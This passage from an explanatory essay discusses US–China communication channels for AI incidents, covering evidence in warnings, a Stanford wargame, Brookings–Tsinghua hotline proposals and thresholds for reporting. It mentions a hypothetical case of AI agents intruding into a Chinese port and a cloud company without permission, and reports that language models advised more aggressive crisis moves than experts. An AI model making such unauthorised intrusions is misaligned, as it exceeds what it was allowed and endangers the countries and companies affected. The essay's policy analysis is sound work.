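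Now suppose that each message must include technical records, which Washington can supply for 80 of the accidents but can fake for only 10 of the attacks. Beijing receives 90 messages with records, and 80 of them, or 89 per cent, are true. Such evidence would do more to prevent retaliation than a faster apology without evidence. But some evidence would prove less than it seemed to. If Washington announced that the agents would stop at six o'clock and they did, Beijing would know that Washington could stop them, but not whether Washington had sent them.

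### Exercises and proposals

The two governments could look for these problems in a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis. They have not announced a joint one on AI, and unofficial games have mostly had players from one side. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford University ran a wargame in which 214 national security experts played American decision-makers in a fictional US–China crisis. The researchers then gave language models the same choices. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario significantly affected their choices. These results are a reason for caution about letting a model advise a government during a crisis. The game did not test whether Chinese officials would answer an American warning.

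The most detailed joint work comes from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. The Straits Times described proposals that two participants published in September 2026. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, which a government could use to say that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last category is valuable because it lets a government send a first message before it knows the cause. Melanie Sisson of Brookings focuses on preventing the worst incidents, and would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

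Jiang's military line would reach people who could stop a counterattack, but it would face the problem Freeman describes, and Beijing could close it after the next quarrel over Taiwan. A line between civilian cyber agencies might survive such a quarrel more easily, but its staff couldn't give orders to the armed forces. The two governments could link the lines by having civilian duty officers take every message, with a standing instruction to pass the most serious ones to the military at once.

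The two governments would still need to decide which incidents to report. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao supports Sisson's idea of starting with a ranking of AI risks, and wants each country to recognise the other's security red lines. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* recommends beginning with a working group on one or two narrow subjects, because choices made early in the dialogue will have an outsized effect. Defining a reportable incident would be a suitable subject.

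In the imagined version of the Hugging Face attack, that definition would determine which intrusions required an alert. If the threshold were an attack on nuclear systems or critical infrastructure, the intrusion into the Chinese port might count, but the one at the cloud company might not. If it were a threat to national security, as in Bessent's September proposal, each government could decide for itself, and a government embarrassed by the incident would probably decide it wasn't serious. A lower threshold would cover any case in which one country's AI system entered the other's computers without permission. Officials would have less to argue about, but they would have to send more notices, and a rival could use each one as evidence of American or Chinese carelessness.

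The lower threshold has the advantage of giving duty officers regular work, as missile notices did for the nuclear risk reduction centres. They would learn whom to contact in each company and how long a translation takes. Even without incidents, they could exchange a test message every day. If the Chinese officers stopped replying during a dispute over chips, the American officers would find out before they had anything urgent to send.
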